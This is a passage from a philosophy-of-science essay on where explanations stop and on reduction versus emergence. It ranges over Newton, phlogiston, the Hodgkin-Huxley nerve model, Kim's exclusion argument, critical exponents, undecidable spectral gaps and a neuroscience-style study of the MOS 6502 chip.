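We can also calculate the moon's acceleration from its orbit, without mentioning gravity. In modern figures, the orbit has a radius *r* of 3.84 × 10⁸ metres and takes *T* = 2.36 × 10⁶ seconds, so the acceleration is

4π²*r*/*T*² ≈ 0.0027 metres per second per second.

The two results could easily have disagreed. If gravity weakened with the cube of the distance, for example, the first would have been 60 times smaller. The same law also accounted for the tides, the paths of comets and the slight flattening of the earth at its poles. Henry Cavendish did not measure the attraction between two objects in a laboratory until 1798, but pendulums on the earth and the motion of the moon already gave separate measurements of the earth's pull.

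Leibniz complained that attraction across empty space was an *occult quality*, the kind of hidden power that Molière had mocked. Newton replied in his *Opticks* that we learn nothing by giving each kind of thing its own occult quality. But he thought it would be a great step to derive a few general principles of motion from observation and show how the properties of all bodies follow from them, even if nobody had found the causes of those principles. This is a good answer because it doesn't depend on whether gravity has a cause.

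### Phlogiston

Many eighteenth-century chemists believed that things burn by giving off a substance called phlogiston. The theory also explained much more than burning. They said that a candle in a closed jar goes out when the air can absorb no more phlogiston. They also thought that heated metal turns to powder because it loses phlogiston, and that heating the powder with charcoal turns it back into metal because charcoal is rich in phlogiston. The theory seemed to imply that nothing could get heavier when it lost phlogiston.

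But metals do get heavier when they turn to powder. Some defenders suggested that phlogiston had negative weight. Since wood leaves only a little light ash, losing phlogiston could then make a thing heavier or lighter in the theory, which no longer predicted which would happen.

Antoine Lavoisier proposed that a burning substance takes something from the air, and he could measure how much it took. He heated mercury for twelve days in contact with 50 cubic inches of air. The air shrank by 7 or 8 cubic inches, and a red powder formed on the mercury. When he collected the powder and heated it more strongly, it turned back into mercury and gave off 7 or 8 cubic inches of gas, in which a candle burned brilliantly. He later named the gas oxygen.

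Phlogiston was still a much better starting point than the dormitive virtue, because it led to definite predictions that let chemists discover it was wrong. So these tests can identify a principle worth investigating, but they cannot guarantee that it is true.

Bogardus ends explanation in God's purposes, which does worse as a starting point. Carrier objects that people who explain the laws of physics by God's purposes fit those purposes to the laws we already know. None of them predicted the size of the universe or the existence of quarks. Bogardus can reply that we often explain what people do by their purposes without predicting it exactly. But we can usually check a person's purposes against their other actions. Bogardus also mentions the possibility that God created every universe worth having, which would make it even harder to say what Bogardus's view rules out.

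### Feeling that one has reached the bottom

People may also stop asking questions because they think they already know the answers. Waytz (2017), in *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, expects that most people in the street would say that they understand how a refrigerator works, but that few could explain it step by step. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil studied this overconfidence in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure:

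1. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zip and a can opener.
3. They wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of how four of these items worked.
4. They answered a question about each that required knowing the mechanism, and then read an expert's explanation.
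5. They rated their understanding again on the same scale.

Participants rated their understanding lower after trying to explain the items. They overestimated their grasp of mechanisms more than their knowledge of national capitals, film plots or how to cook pasta. Other researchers have found the same illusion in experts and children.

One likely cause is that people confuse knowing what a device does with knowing how its parts do it, as *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests. Someone who asks "How does this work?" while trying to connect a phone to a speaker usually wants instructions, not an explanation of radio waves.

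*Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers et al., 2023) reports three experiments in which trying to explain one thing also lowered people's ratings of how well they understood unrelated things. After trying to explain a zip, for example, they said they knew less about how snow forms. The usual interpretation is that the attempt shows people the gaps in what they know about zips, but it may make them more modest in general, without showing them exactly what they are missing. Even so, their first ratings seem to have been too high.

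The participants judged their knowledge of things experts already understood, so the experiments don't show whether physicists are likely to mistake a relative terminal for an absolute one. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues that we should take seriously the possibility that scientists have the illusion too. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, replies that an incomplete explanation need not involve an illusion if scientists treat it as provisional. But even such scientists can miss a particular gap, so their feeling that nothing is left to explain is weak evidence that they have reached an absolute terminal.

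Bogardus might cite these experiments in his support. He thinks people mistakenly believe they understand why the window broke, because they are used to bricks with ordinary histories and fill in the missing part without noticing. But Rozenblit and Keil's participants had to answer questions about how the devices worked, which could reveal gaps in their knowledge. Someone who knows about the brick's impact and the theory of fracture could answer every question about how the window broke, and would be unable to answer only when asked where the brick came from.

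## Where explanations by mechanism stop

Most explanations by mechanism stop well above the level of atoms. Someone can explain step by step how a zip works, for example, without knowing why its metal teeth keep their shape. *Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) describes where biologists stop, and why.

On their account, a mechanism's parts and activities regularly produce a certain change from a starting condition to a finishing one. Mechanisms nest inside one another. A sodium channel is a protein that lets sodium ions into a nerve cell, and its opening is one component of the mechanism that changes the cell's voltage. That mechanism is a component of the one by which nerve cells signal to each other, which is a component of most of what the brain does.

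Descriptions of nested mechanisms *bottom out* in parts and activities that a field accepts as unproblematic. For molecular biologists and neurobiologists, the parts are molecules and ions. The activities are mechanical, such as pushing and fitting; electrochemical, such as attracting and bonding; energetic, such as diffusion; and occasionally electromagnetic. Biologists rarely continue to the quantum mechanics of chemical bonds, because it seldom helps answer their questions. Where a description stops therefore depends on the field, and can change as the field does.

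Scientists can find an explanation intelligible even if it is false. In 1954 James Watson proposed that RNA has holes of different shapes, and that each kind of amino acid falls into its own hole, which puts the amino acids in the right order to form a protein. Biologists easily understood this. But they soon found that most of the RNA in cells is very similar in different species, so its holes could hardly account for the differences between those species' proteins.

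According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science*, Stuart Glennan argued in 1996 that mechanisms are the "secret connexion" that Hume sought between cause and effect. A mechanism connects a cause with its effect only through further activities, which have causes and effects of their own. Glennan expected this series of mechanisms to end in basic laws of physics, which have no mechanism behind them.

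### Which parts belong to a mechanism

A nerve cell has many parts that do not help to produce its electrical impulses. Craver, in *When mechanistic models explain*, proposes finding the relevant ones by two kinds of experiment:

- From below, an experimenter changes a part and watches the whole. For example, the pufferfish poison tetrodotoxin blocks sodium channels, and the cell stops producing impulses.
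- From above, an experimenter changes what the whole is doing and watches the part. Injecting current can make the cell fire, and its sodium channels then open.

Something is part of the mechanism that produces a nerve impulse if changing it changes the impulse and changing the impulse changes it. Both conditions are needed. The first alone would include too much, because serious damage to almost any part of a cell will stop it firing. The second alone would include the faint magnetic field that every impulse creates, although the field does not help to produce the impulse.

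*A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms* discusses critics' objection that nobody can change an impulse without also changing its parts, because the impulse partly consists of channels opening. In response to this objection, Craver, Glennan and Povich revise the test in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*. In their version, injecting current changes what triggers the impulse, and a part is relevant if it lies on the causal path from that trigger to the result. The revised test seems to describe the experiments better.

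### The equations for the nerve impulse

The inside of a resting nerve cell is about 65 millivolts more negative than the outside. There is more sodium outside the cell and more potassium inside. During an impulse, the voltage rises above zero and falls back within a few thousandths of a second.

Hodgkin and Huxley (1952), in *A Quantitative Description of Membrane Current and Its Application to Conduction*, explained this with equations based on their experiments on the giant nerve fibre of the squid. They had used a *voltage clamp*, a circuit that holds the voltage across the cell's membrane at a chosen value, and measured the current that crossed the membrane. By removing sodium from the surrounding seawater, they could work out how much of the current sodium carried and how much potassium carried. With the modern constants in The Physiological Society's *A companion guide to the Hodgkin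 Huxley papers* (2022), their main equation is

*I* = *C* d*V*/d*t* + 120*m*³*h*(*V* − 50) + 36*n*⁴(*V* + 77) + 0.3(*V* + 54.4).

*I* is the current through each square centimetre of membrane, in microamperes, and *V* is the voltage inside the cell, in millivolts. *C* is the membrane's capacity to store charge, which is 1 microfarad per square centimetre. The last three terms are the currents carried by sodium, potassium and a small leak of other ions. Each is the product of a conductance, which measures how easily the ions get through, and the voltage that drives them. Sodium, for example, stops flowing at 50 millivolts because the electric force balances sodium's tendency to diffuse inwards.

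The numbers 120 and 36 are the greatest possible conductances, in millisiemens per square centimetre. The variables *m*, *h* and *n* lie between 0 and 1 and determine how much of that conductance is available. Each follows an equation of the form

d*n*/d*t* = α(1 − *n*) − β*n*,

where α and β depend on the voltage. Per millisecond, at 6.3 °C, they are:

| Variable | α | β |
|---|---|---|
| *n* (potassium) | 0.01(*V* + 55) / (1 − exp[−(*V* + 55)/10]) | 0.125 exp[−(*V* + 65)/80] |
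| *m* (sodium, switching on) | 0.1(*V* + 40) / (1 − exp[−(*V* + 40)/10]) | 4 exp[−(*V* + 65)/18] |
| *h* (sodium, switching off) | 0.07 exp[−(*V* + 65)/20] | 1 / (1 + exp[−(*V* + 35)/10]) |

At a fixed voltage, *n* settles at α/(α + β). At −65 millivolts this is 0.32, so *n*⁴ is about 0.01 and the potassium conductance is 0.37. The potassium current is 4.4 microamperes outwards, and the sodium and leak currents are 1.2 and 3.2 microamperes inwards. These cancel, so the cell stays at rest. At 0 millivolts, *n* settles at 0.91 and the potassium conductance is about 67 times as large.

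The variables change at different speeds. At 0 millivolts, the time constant 1/(α + β) is 0.24 milliseconds for *m*, 1.0 for *h* and 1.6 for *n*, so when a stimulus raises the voltage far enough, *m* responds first. Sodium flows in, which raises the voltage further and lets in more sodium. Then *h* falls, shutting off the sodium, and *n* rises, letting potassium out, which brings the voltage back down.

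Hodgkin and Huxley chose the exponents to fit the shape of their records. When the voltage rises, the potassium conductance increases only after a delay, but when the voltage drops again, the conductance falls immediately. A fourth power reproduces both behaviors, since (1 − e⁻ᵗ)⁴ starts off nearly flat, while (e⁻ᵗ)⁴ = e⁻⁴ᵗ is an ordinary exponential fall. A fifth or sixth power might have fitted the delay better, but they didn't think the improvement was worth the complication.

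### What they predicted

Hodgkin and Huxley obtained all these formulas from voltage-clamp records, in which no impulse can occur. They then calculated what would happen if the voltage were free to change. The Cambridge computer was out of action for six months, so Huxley used a hand-cranked calculating machine. The Physiological Society reports that calculating an impulse travelling along the fibre took three weeks.

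To calculate the travelling nerve impulse, Huxley had to guess its speed. If the guess was too high or too low, the calculated voltage went off towards infinity. It returned to rest only at a speed of 18.8 metres per second. He and Hodgkin had measured 21.2 metres per second in the same fibre.

The calculations also gave roughly the right shape and size of impulse, and the brief period afterwards when the nerve cannot fire again. They even reproduced a strange effect in which a nerve fires when a current that has been making its inside *more* negative suddenly stops. The calculated exchange of potassium ions was too large, an error that Hodgkin and Huxley could not explain.

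### From fitted curves to channels

The formulas for α and β described how the conductances depend on voltage, but Hodgkin and Huxley could not explain why, so their theory took the voltage-dependent conductances as primitives. They had hoped to find the mechanism, and first supposed that a negatively charged carrier molecule ferries sodium across the membrane. But this would have produced a large outward current before the inward one, and their experiments showed no sign of it. They then suggested that potassium can cross only where four charged particles are all in position, which would account for *n*⁴. But they warned that the success of the equations was no evidence for this mechanism, since quite different equations might have done as well.

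They could still infer something about the mechanism from their measurements. A voltage change of only 4 millivolts could multiply the sodium conductance by e, or about 2.7. If the conductance depended on a single electron's charge crossing the whole membrane, the same increase would take about 25 millivolts. So something in the membrane must behave as though it carried about six charges.

In the 1960s, Bertil Hille and Clay Armstrong began to argue that the ions pass through proteins with a pore and a gate. Craver recounts that at meetings, prominent scientists would ask anyone who said "channel" to declare first that the word had no implications about mechanism. The evidence gradually convinced them. In 1973 researchers detected the tiny current that the gates' charges produce when they move. In 1980 Fred Sigworth and Erwin Neher published recordings from single sodium channels, which switch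 abruptly between open and closed.

Roderick MacKinnon and colleagues published the first structure of a potassium channel, one from a bacterium, in 1998. It explained how a channel can let potassium through while keeping out sodium, whose ions are smaller. Four protein subunits surround the pore, and rings of oxygen atoms line its narrowest part. In water, the oxygen atoms of water molecules surround an ion, and pulling them away takes energy. The protein's oxygen atoms are at the right distance to replace them for a potassium ion but too far apart to replace them for a sodium ion, so sodium mostly stays outside.

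Acid opens this bacterial channel, so its structure didn't explain the effect of voltage. MacKinnon's laboratory published structures of channels that voltage opens in 2003 and 2005. In these channels, each of the four subunits has a positively charged segment that moves when the voltage changes, which helps open the pore. The amount of charge that moves explains why the conductance depends so steeply on the voltage. The four segments also match the exponent in *n*⁴, though partly by luck, since a sodium channel also has four such segments and its exponent is 3.

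Biologists now explain the conductances by the shapes and charges of proteins, the attraction between ions and oxygen atoms, and the random motion of molecules. With these as the new primitives, the explanation of the nerve impulse now relies on forces between electric charges, as the explanation of the broken cup did.

### Whether the 1952 model was already an explanation

Craver thinks that the equations alone did not explain the impulse. He compares them to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the planets' apparent positions using circles that nobody needed to believe in. The variables *m*, *h* and *n* had no known counterparts in the membrane, and a table of numbers could have replaced their formulas. Craver allows that Hodgkin and Huxley had a partial explanation, because they also knew that ions cross the membrane and change its voltage. He thinks a full explanation was not possible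 until scientists discovered how channels work.

Levy, in *What was Hodgkin and Huxley’s Achievement?*, replies that leaving out the structure of the channels was an advantage. It let Hodgkin and Huxley treat the behaviour of the whole cell as the sum of many independent gates, each either open or closed. Suppose each gate is open half the time. With ten gates, the total conductance typically varies by about 32 per cent around its average, but with 10,000 by only 1 per cent. Many abruptly switching gates therefore produce a smooth current. The recordings of single channels confirmed this picture before anyone knew the structure of a channel.

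Levy may claim too much for the 1952 equations, because they would be equally true of a membrane whose conductance varied smoothly everywhere. He accepts that Hodgkin and Huxley held the picture of separate gates only tentatively.

The comparison with Ptolemy is too harsh. Ptolemy fitted his circles to the motions of the planets and predicted more of the same motions, whereas Hodgkin and Huxley fitted their curves to measurements of a membrane at fixed voltages and predicted something different, the speed of a travelling impulse. Experimenters could also measure the conductances and change them. Hodgkin and Huxley called the changes in permeability "a sufficient explanation" of the phenomena they had calculated. Pence (2017), in *Potential Controversies*, also argues that the model was causal and, in an important sense, explanatory.

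The model seems to have explained the impulse in terms of the conductances without explaining the conductances themselves. Craver is right that there was more to discover. But that means the 1952 explanation failed only if an explanation must explain its own starting point, and the example of the brick and the window gave us good reason to reject that requirement.

### The peg and the hole

Craver thinks that mechanistic explanations improve when they include the relevant details of the mechanism. In *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, Franklin-Hall (2016) objects that mechanists have not said clearly enough which level of detail is right.

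Hilary Putnam gave an example in 1975 in which more detail seems to make an explanation worse. A board has a round hole one inch across and a square hole one inch wide. A square peg slightly less than an inch wide, say 15/16 of an inch, goes through the square hole but not the round one. This is because the peg and the board are rigid, and the peg measures

15/16 × √2 ≈ 1.33 inches

from corner to corner. We could instead describe every atom in the peg and the board, and calculate that no possible push would get the peg through the round hole. Putnam thought that this would be a terrible explanation, if it was one at all. It would bury the relevant facts among irrelevant ones, and it would apply only to this peg, while the geometry applies equally to pegs of wood and steel.

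Stephen Yablo's principle of *proportionality* (1992) makes this more exact by requiring a cause to be just specific enough to produce its effect. When the pigeon that pecks at anything red pecks at a scarlet tile, "it was scarlet" is too specific, since the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson tile, and "it was coloured" is too general, since the pigeon would not have pecked at a blue one. The proportional cause is that the tile was red. For the peg, the proportional cause is its rigidity together with its size and shape.

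Reductionists can reply that Putnam's explanation assumes the peg is rigid, while the atoms explain why it is. Elliott Sober argued in 1999 that a longer explanation may tell us more even if we find it tedious, and that science aims at depth as well as generality. An explanation in terms of atoms also doesn't have to list them all. It can say that strong bonds hold the atoms in place, which is true of many materials.

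This reply shows that the lower level is worth studying, but not that it is always the best place to stop. Someone who asks why the peg won't fit usually already knows that it is rigid, but they would need to hear about the material if they asked why a peg of warm wax went through.

Both kinds of question arise about the nerve impulse. Since the early 1990s, physiologists have used a *dynamic clamp*, in which a computer reads a cell's voltage, calculates the current that a chosen conductance would carry, and injects that current. The cell then fires much as it would if it had the corresponding channels. So an explanation of the impulse's shape has to include the conductances, but not whether proteins or electronics supply them. The conductances don't explain why tetrodotoxin paralyses a human and not a pufferfish, though. That depends on the proteins, because the pufferfish's sodium channels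 have different amino acids where the poison would bind.

Proportionality also needs a limit. Suppose our pigeon also pecks whenever someone tickles it. Then "the tile was red or someone tickled the pigeon" covers more of the cases in which it pecks than "the tile was red" does, but it explains this peck less well, because nobody tickled the pigeon. So we have to decide which properties are natural enough to cite before we can ask which of them is proportional.

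### Do causes drain away to the bottom?

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim raised a more serious doubt about stopping at a higher level. His *exclusion argument* concludes that many higher-level properties don't cause anything. Take the thirst that seems to make someone reach for a glass:

1. The thirst depends on a physical state of the person's brain.
2. The reaching is a physical event, so it has a sufficient physical cause. Suppose this is the brain state.
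3. The thirst is not identical to the brain state.
4. No event has two separate sufficient causes, except in cases of coincidence, as when two bullets hit a man's heart at the same moment.
5. The reaching is not a coincidence of this kind.
6. So the brain state causes the reaching, and the thirst does not.

Kim aimed this argument at philosophers who think that mental properties depend on physical ones without being identical to them. In *Do Causal Powers Drain Away?* (2003), Ned Block objected that the argument also applies below the level of the brain. The brain state depends on the state of its molecules, which depends on the state of their atoms, and so on. By the same reasoning, the causal powers at each level would belong to the level below. If there is no lowest level, which the evidence leaves open, causal powers would drain away and nothing would cause anything. But bricks break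 windows whether or not there is a lowest level, so Block concluded that something is wrong with the argument.

Kim answered that thirst and its neural basis are properties of the same person, so they are rival candidates for the cause of what that person does. A brain and its molecules are a different case, because a whole has causal powers that its parts lack. A ten-kilogram table can press on a floor with a force that none of its atoms could exert. So the argument does not imply that the causal powers of a whole belong to its parts instead.

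This is not quite enough, because having molecules or atoms arranged in a certain way is also a property of the whole brain, so these properties might still compete as causes. Kim further answered that they may be one property described in several ways. If being water is the same as being H₂O, there is only one cause, and no causal power can drain from one level to another. This would hold however far down the descriptions went.

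But identity is harder to defend when the same higher-level property can have different physical bases. Membranes with different proteins can have the same conductance, so this conductance cannot be identical to having one particular protein. Kim could say that the conductance is identical to a different physical property in each kind of membrane. Each membrane's conductance would then still have effects, but we would lose the advantage of stopping at conductance, which was that a single property explained why all these membranes behave alike.

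It may be better to reject step 4. The tile's being red and its being scarlet were each enough to make the pigeon peck, but they were not separate in the way two bullets are, because being scarlet is a way of being red. Craver and Bechtel make the related point that a mechanism consists of its working parts and so is not a further cause alongside them. They think that causes act only within a level. The opening of channels and the rise in conductance are therefore not rival causes of the impulse. If this is right, a physiologist can explain the impulse by conductances without first finding out whether physics has a lowest level.

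## Why knowing the basic parts may not give understanding of the whole

The explanations so far have gone from a whole, such as a cup or a nerve, to its parts. Going from the parts back to the whole is often harder. In *More Is Different*, Anderson (1972) separated two claims that are easy to confuse. Anderson fully accepted the reductionist hypothesis, that everything obeys the same few basic laws, but rejected the *constructionist* hypothesis, that someone who knew those laws could reconstruct the world from them.

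Some metals, for example, lose all their electrical resistance when cold enough. According to Anderson, physicists had every basic law they needed to explain this 30 years before they did. They lacked the idea that electrons in the metal pair up and move together, which studying single electrons would not have suggested.

Anderson's simplest example is ammonia. Chemists describe its molecule as a pyramid, with a nitrogen atom at the top and three hydrogen atoms at the base. The laws of quantum mechanics are the same for both sides of the base, so a molecule whose state does not change over time must be an equal mixture of the pyramid and its inverse. A molecule that starts out as a pyramid inverts about 30 billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide has the same shape but is twice as heavy, and it inverts at a tenth of that rate. Nobody has seen phosphorus trifluoride, which is heavier still,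 invert at a measurable rate. A sugar molecule, with about 40 atoms, never turns into its mirror image. Because the laws are symmetrical, they don't determine which way the sugar twists, so a chemist has to find out by experiment.

Anderson challenged readers to predict ammonia's inversion from the basic laws without first describing the molecule as a pyramid. Chemists can now calculate the inversion rate well, but they usually begin by giving the atoms definite positions, which reintroduces the pyramidal shape.

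All of this is consistent with Weinberg's view that the laws of physics explain chemistry whether or not anyone can do the calculation. But when knowing the parts doesn't lead to understanding of the whole, there may be no derivation, the derivation may be too long to carry out, or people may be able to carry it out and still not understand the result.

### Details that make no difference

If you warm a sealed flask of liquid carbon dioxide, the liquid becomes less dense and the vapour above it becomes denser. At 31 °C, the *critical point*, they become identical. Just below this point, the difference in density is proportional to *t*^β, where *t* is how far the temperature is below the critical temperature, as a fraction of it, and β is a number called a *critical exponent*. Other kinds of order disappear in the same way. A magnet loses its magnetic order at its critical temperature, and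 two liquids that separate into layers may mix completely at theirs.

*Ising Universality in Three Dimensions* (1995) collects measured values of β, including these:

| Substance | What disappears | Critical temperature (kelvin) | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen | Difference in density | 33 | 0.326 ± 0.003 |
| Carbon dioxide | Difference in density | 304 | 0.324 ± 0.002 |
| Ethane | Difference in density | 305 | 0.327 ± 0.002 |
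| Isobutyric acid and water | Difference between two layers | 299 | 0.326 ± 0.003 |
| Iron difluoride | Magnetic order | 78 | 0.325 ± 0.002 |

The critical temperatures depend on the forces in each substance, but the exponents agree. Some experiments have found other values, such as 0.297 for manganese dichloride and 0.355 for caesium. It is often hard to say why, though some experimenters ignored corrections that become important slightly away from the critical point. *Critical Phenomena and Renormalization-Group Theory*, a later review, finds that the experiments substantially agree with one another and with theory, but are less accurate than the theory.

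The theory uses the *Ising model*, a grid of sites that each point up or down, where neighbours have less energy if they point the same way. For a fluid, "up" can mean that a molecule is present and "down" that the site is empty. The 1995 simulations of three such models gave β = 0.3267 ± 0.0010. In *Bootstrapping the 3d Ising Stress Tensor*, Chang, Dommes and colleagues (2024) calculated two related exponents, ν = 0.62997097 and η = 0.036297612. Since β = ν(1 + η)/2, these give β ≈ 0.32642. They used the fact that the system looks the same at every scale at the critical point, and worked out which exponents are consistent with this, without following any molecules.

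To see why the details of the forces drop out, imagine looking at an Ising model through lenses that blur it more and more. Physicists call this *coarse-graining*:

1. Divide the grid into cubes of eight sites.
2. Replace each cube with a single site that points the way most of the eight do. Toss a coin if they are tied.
3. Work out which forces between the new sites would make each pattern of them as common as it was in the original.
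4. Shrink the picture until the new sites are as close together as the old ones were, and start again.

The forces change in every round. According to the 1995 simulations, each round multiplies the temperature's distance from the critical point by 2^1.587, or 3.004. It multiplies the most persistent of the other differences between models by 2^−0.82, or 0.57. After ten rounds, the distance from the critical point has grown about 60,000 times, while less than half a per cent of the other difference is left. Two substances that start with quite different forces therefore end up with nearly the same description.

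We can also get β in this way. Taking a majority vote turns a small surplus of "up" sites into a larger one, and in the simulations each round multiplies the surplus by 1.4325. So the surplus grows 1.4325 times whenever *t* grows 3.004 times. If the surplus is proportional to *t*^β, then

3.004^β = 1.4325, so β ≈ 0.327.

The exponent β still depends on a few facts about a substance, which coarse-graining separates from the many that don't affect it. For example, β is 1/8 in a flat sheet, and about 0.37 in magnets whose atoms can point in any direction instead of only up or down.

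### Is this a reduction?

The philosopher Robert Batterman thinks explanations of this kind do not fit the usual picture of reduction. In *The Devil in the Details* (2002), he distinguishes asking why one system behaves as it does from asking why many different systems behave alike. A complete derivation from the forces between carbon dioxide molecules might explain why carbon dioxide behaves as it does, but it would not apply to hydrogen or magnets. Someone could have such a derivation for every substance and still see it as a coincidence that all the derivations gave 0.326.

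Batterman also points out that the theory is about infinite systems. In a finite system, the quantities that physicists calculate are built from a finite number of smooth curves, so they are smooth too. The sharp change at a critical point requires infinitely many particles, which no real sample contains. Anderson had similarly said that to derive such behaviour from the basic laws, we would have to solve a problem with infinitely many bodies and then apply the answer to a finite one.

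Jeremy Butterfield replied in 2011, in a paper called *Less is Different*, that we can have new behaviour at the large scale and reduction as well. Coarse-graining starts from the forces between the parts and derives the result that most of their details fade. It is a deduction of the kind that Nagel required, but about a whole class of systems. An infinite system is also a good approximation to a large finite one. A sample a centimetre across is about 30 million atoms wide, so the infinite theory should fail only when *t* is below about

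(3 × 10⁷)^−1.587 ≈ 10⁻¹².

That is a trillionth of the critical temperature, which is far too small a difference for anyone to notice.

This reply seems right about derivation, though nobody has carried out step 3 exactly for real carbon dioxide. Physicists have to judge from its symmetries and from measurements that it belongs with the Ising model. But Batterman is right about understanding, because the shared exponent stops looking like a coincidence only when we know which details make no difference. As with proportional causes, we would not learn that from a longer list of details.

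### Questions that no method can answer

Some systems have a large-scale property that no general method can calculate from the forces between their parts. The proofs rest on Alan Turing's 1936 result that no program can tell in every case whether a given program will eventually stop. Suppose that such a program, H, existed. Then we could write a program D that takes the text of any program P and uses H to check whether P would stop if it ran on its own text. D then does the opposite, running for ever if P would stop and stopping if P would not. If D ran on its own text, it would stop if and only if it did not stop, which is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

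*More Really is Different* (Gu, Weedbrook and colleagues, 2008) shows that no method can always calculate the magnetisation of an infinite Ising model from the forces between its sites. The proof builds computers out of these models. It uses small blocks of sites whose lowest-energy arrangement carries out a step of logic, with the input along one edge and the output along the opposite edge. When identical groups of blocks cover a plane, successive rows hold successive stages of a computation. A magnetic field along the first row supplies the starting data. Additional "magnifier" blocks point entirely one way if the signal passing through them is 1 and entirely the other way if it is 0, so the magnetisation of the whole lattice depends on how the computation turns out. A method that could always calculate the magnetisation would therefore answer questions that no program can answer.

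Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf (2015), in *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap*, proved a similar result about the *spectral gap*, the least energy needed to lift a quantum system out of its lowest state. Whether a material has a gap affects much of its behaviour at low temperatures. For each whole number *n*, they described a square lattice of particles with the same forces between neighbours everywhere. The lattice has a gap of at least 1, in suitable units, if a certain computer stops when given *n*, and no gap if the computer runs for ever.

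The forces favour a pattern of squares of ever larger sizes. Along one edge of each square, the particles encode a run of the computer, for as many steps as fit. A run in which the computer stops adds a little energy. If the computer does stop, infinitely many squares in an infinite lattice are large enough to include that step, so the total added energy is unlimited. A simpler arrangement then has the lowest energy, and there is a gap above it. If the computer never stops, the pattern of squares does not have this added energy, and the forces ensure that there is no gap.

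Both papers also show that, for any consistent set of axioms that a computer could list, there is a lattice whose properties nobody can prove from those axioms. The forces still determine whether there is a gap. If the computer stops on *n*, we can prove it by running the computer until it stops. So wherever no proof is possible, the computer must run for ever, and there is no gap. This is awkward for the view that an explanation is a deduction we could write out, because in these cases the parts determine the whole but we cannot deduce the answer from the axioms.

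Gu and colleagues go too far when they say that no law about such a property can follow from the basic interactions. The theorem rules out a single method that works for all lattices, but physicists have solved many particular ones.

### Why it matters that the lattice is infinite

On a finite lattice, the gap comes from a finite table of numbers, so a computer with enough time could always calculate it. Cubitt and colleagues point out that one of their lattices may look gapless as it grows, then suddenly acquire a gap once it is big enough to hold a run in which the encoded computer stops. No program can calculate that size for every such lattice. If one could, we could find out whether the encoded computer ever stops by checking the lattice at that size.

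Gu and colleagues accept that most scientists think finite systems are computable, but argue that even with a supercomputer that could simulate real materials, we would need ideas from infinite systems, such as phase transitions, to understand them. This is true, but that doesn't make their theorem apply to real materials. The infinite theory of carbon dioxide is useful because any ordinary sample behaves very nearly as the theory predicts. We can't rely on this for a lattice whose behaviour might change at any size, so its infinite version may be a poor guide to the finite one.

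Cubitt and colleagues acknowledge that their models are highly artificial, with a very large number of possible states for each particle. They did not know whether the result would survive small changes in the forces, or whether it held for particles in a line. *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap in One Dimension* (2018) extended it to lines, and *Undecidability of the spectral gap in rotationally symmetric Hamiltonians* (2024) extended it to forces with more symmetry. But *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D* (2026) argues that the undecidable behaviour is unstable in one dimension. If that is true more widely, we should not expect to find this behaviour in a real material, because the forces there never exactly match those in the model.

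Calculations become too big to carry out long before any theorem applies. A 10 by 10 square of quantum particles with two states each has 2¹⁰⁰ basic arrangements, or about 10³⁰. Physicists can avoid most of the calculation when a system has some special structure, but they usually need an idea like Anderson's pyramid to find that structure.

### A computer chip as a laboratory animal

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, studied the MOS 6502, a processor whose behaviour could be calculated from its parts. It was used in several early home computers, and a nearly identical chip ran the Atari games console. Other researchers had photographed it under a microscope, mapped the connections among its 3,510 transistors and written a simulator that gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire. Jonas and Kording treated the simulated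 chip as an animal and the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall as its behaviours, to test whether standard methods from neuroscience would reveal how it worked.

Neuroscientists often learn what a part of the brain does by seeing what goes wrong when it is damaged. Jonas and Kording tried this on a chip. They forced each transistor in turn to stay on and checked whether the chip could still draw the first frame of each game.

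| Effect of forcing one transistor on | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games failed | 1,560 |
| Two games failed | 200 |
| One game failed | 186 |
| No game failed | 1,565 |

(The published numbers add up to one too many.) Jonas and Kording say it would be grossly misleading to call some of the 186 "Donkey Kong transistors". Each transistor helps carry out a simple operation, such as adding two binary digits, that a different game might also need.

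Such a transistor is part of the mechanism that draws Donkey Kong. It would probably pass both of Craver's original tests, since changing the transistor affects the game and changing the game affects when the transistor switches. So we can learn from these tests that a part matters without learning what it does.

The other methods gave similarly tempting results. Some transistors' switching rates depended strongly on the brightness of the last dot drawn on the screen, much as some brain cells respond to brightness, but none of the five examined had a direct role in setting it. The average activity in different areas of the chip had rhythms like those of a brain. A statistical test for influence correctly found that the chip's registers, which store numbers briefly, affect its accumulator, which holds results, but in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. Another method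 picked out the chip's clock and the signal for reading or writing memory, which are real and important, but it did not show how the chip processes information.

Electrical engineering students learn a much better explanation. The chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, and sends numbers to a unit that performs arithmetic. This unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. A student who knows this can say what a transistor contributes without looking at any particular game.

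A brain differs from a chip in many ways, as Jonas and Kording admit, and a method that fails on one might work on the other. Their choice of games also made the task harder, because even starting a game uses many operations at once. They suggest that they would have learned more from damaging transistors if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation, and that knowing in advance that processors contain adders would have helped. But most of the differences between the chip and a brain make the chip easier to study. It has one type of transistor, no randomness, and far fewer parts, and the experimenters could record and change all of them. Jonas and Kording conclude that neuroscientists could understand a processor, but not with current approaches. Researchers looking for circuits inside artificial neural networks face a related difficulty.

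The simulator already derived everything the chip would do from its transistors and their connections. This is about all that Anderson's constructionist could want, but someone who had only the simulator would still not understand the chip.

### Whether experience needs new basic laws

The engineer's explanation of the chip is complete because it only has to explain what the chip does. Joseph Levine argued in 1983 that conscious experience is different because physical explanations of it leave an *explanatory gap*. He compared the claim that heat is the motion of molecules with the claim that pain is the firing of C-fibres. C-fibres are a kind of nerve fibre, and philosophers use their firing to stand for whatever happens in the nervous system when something hurts.

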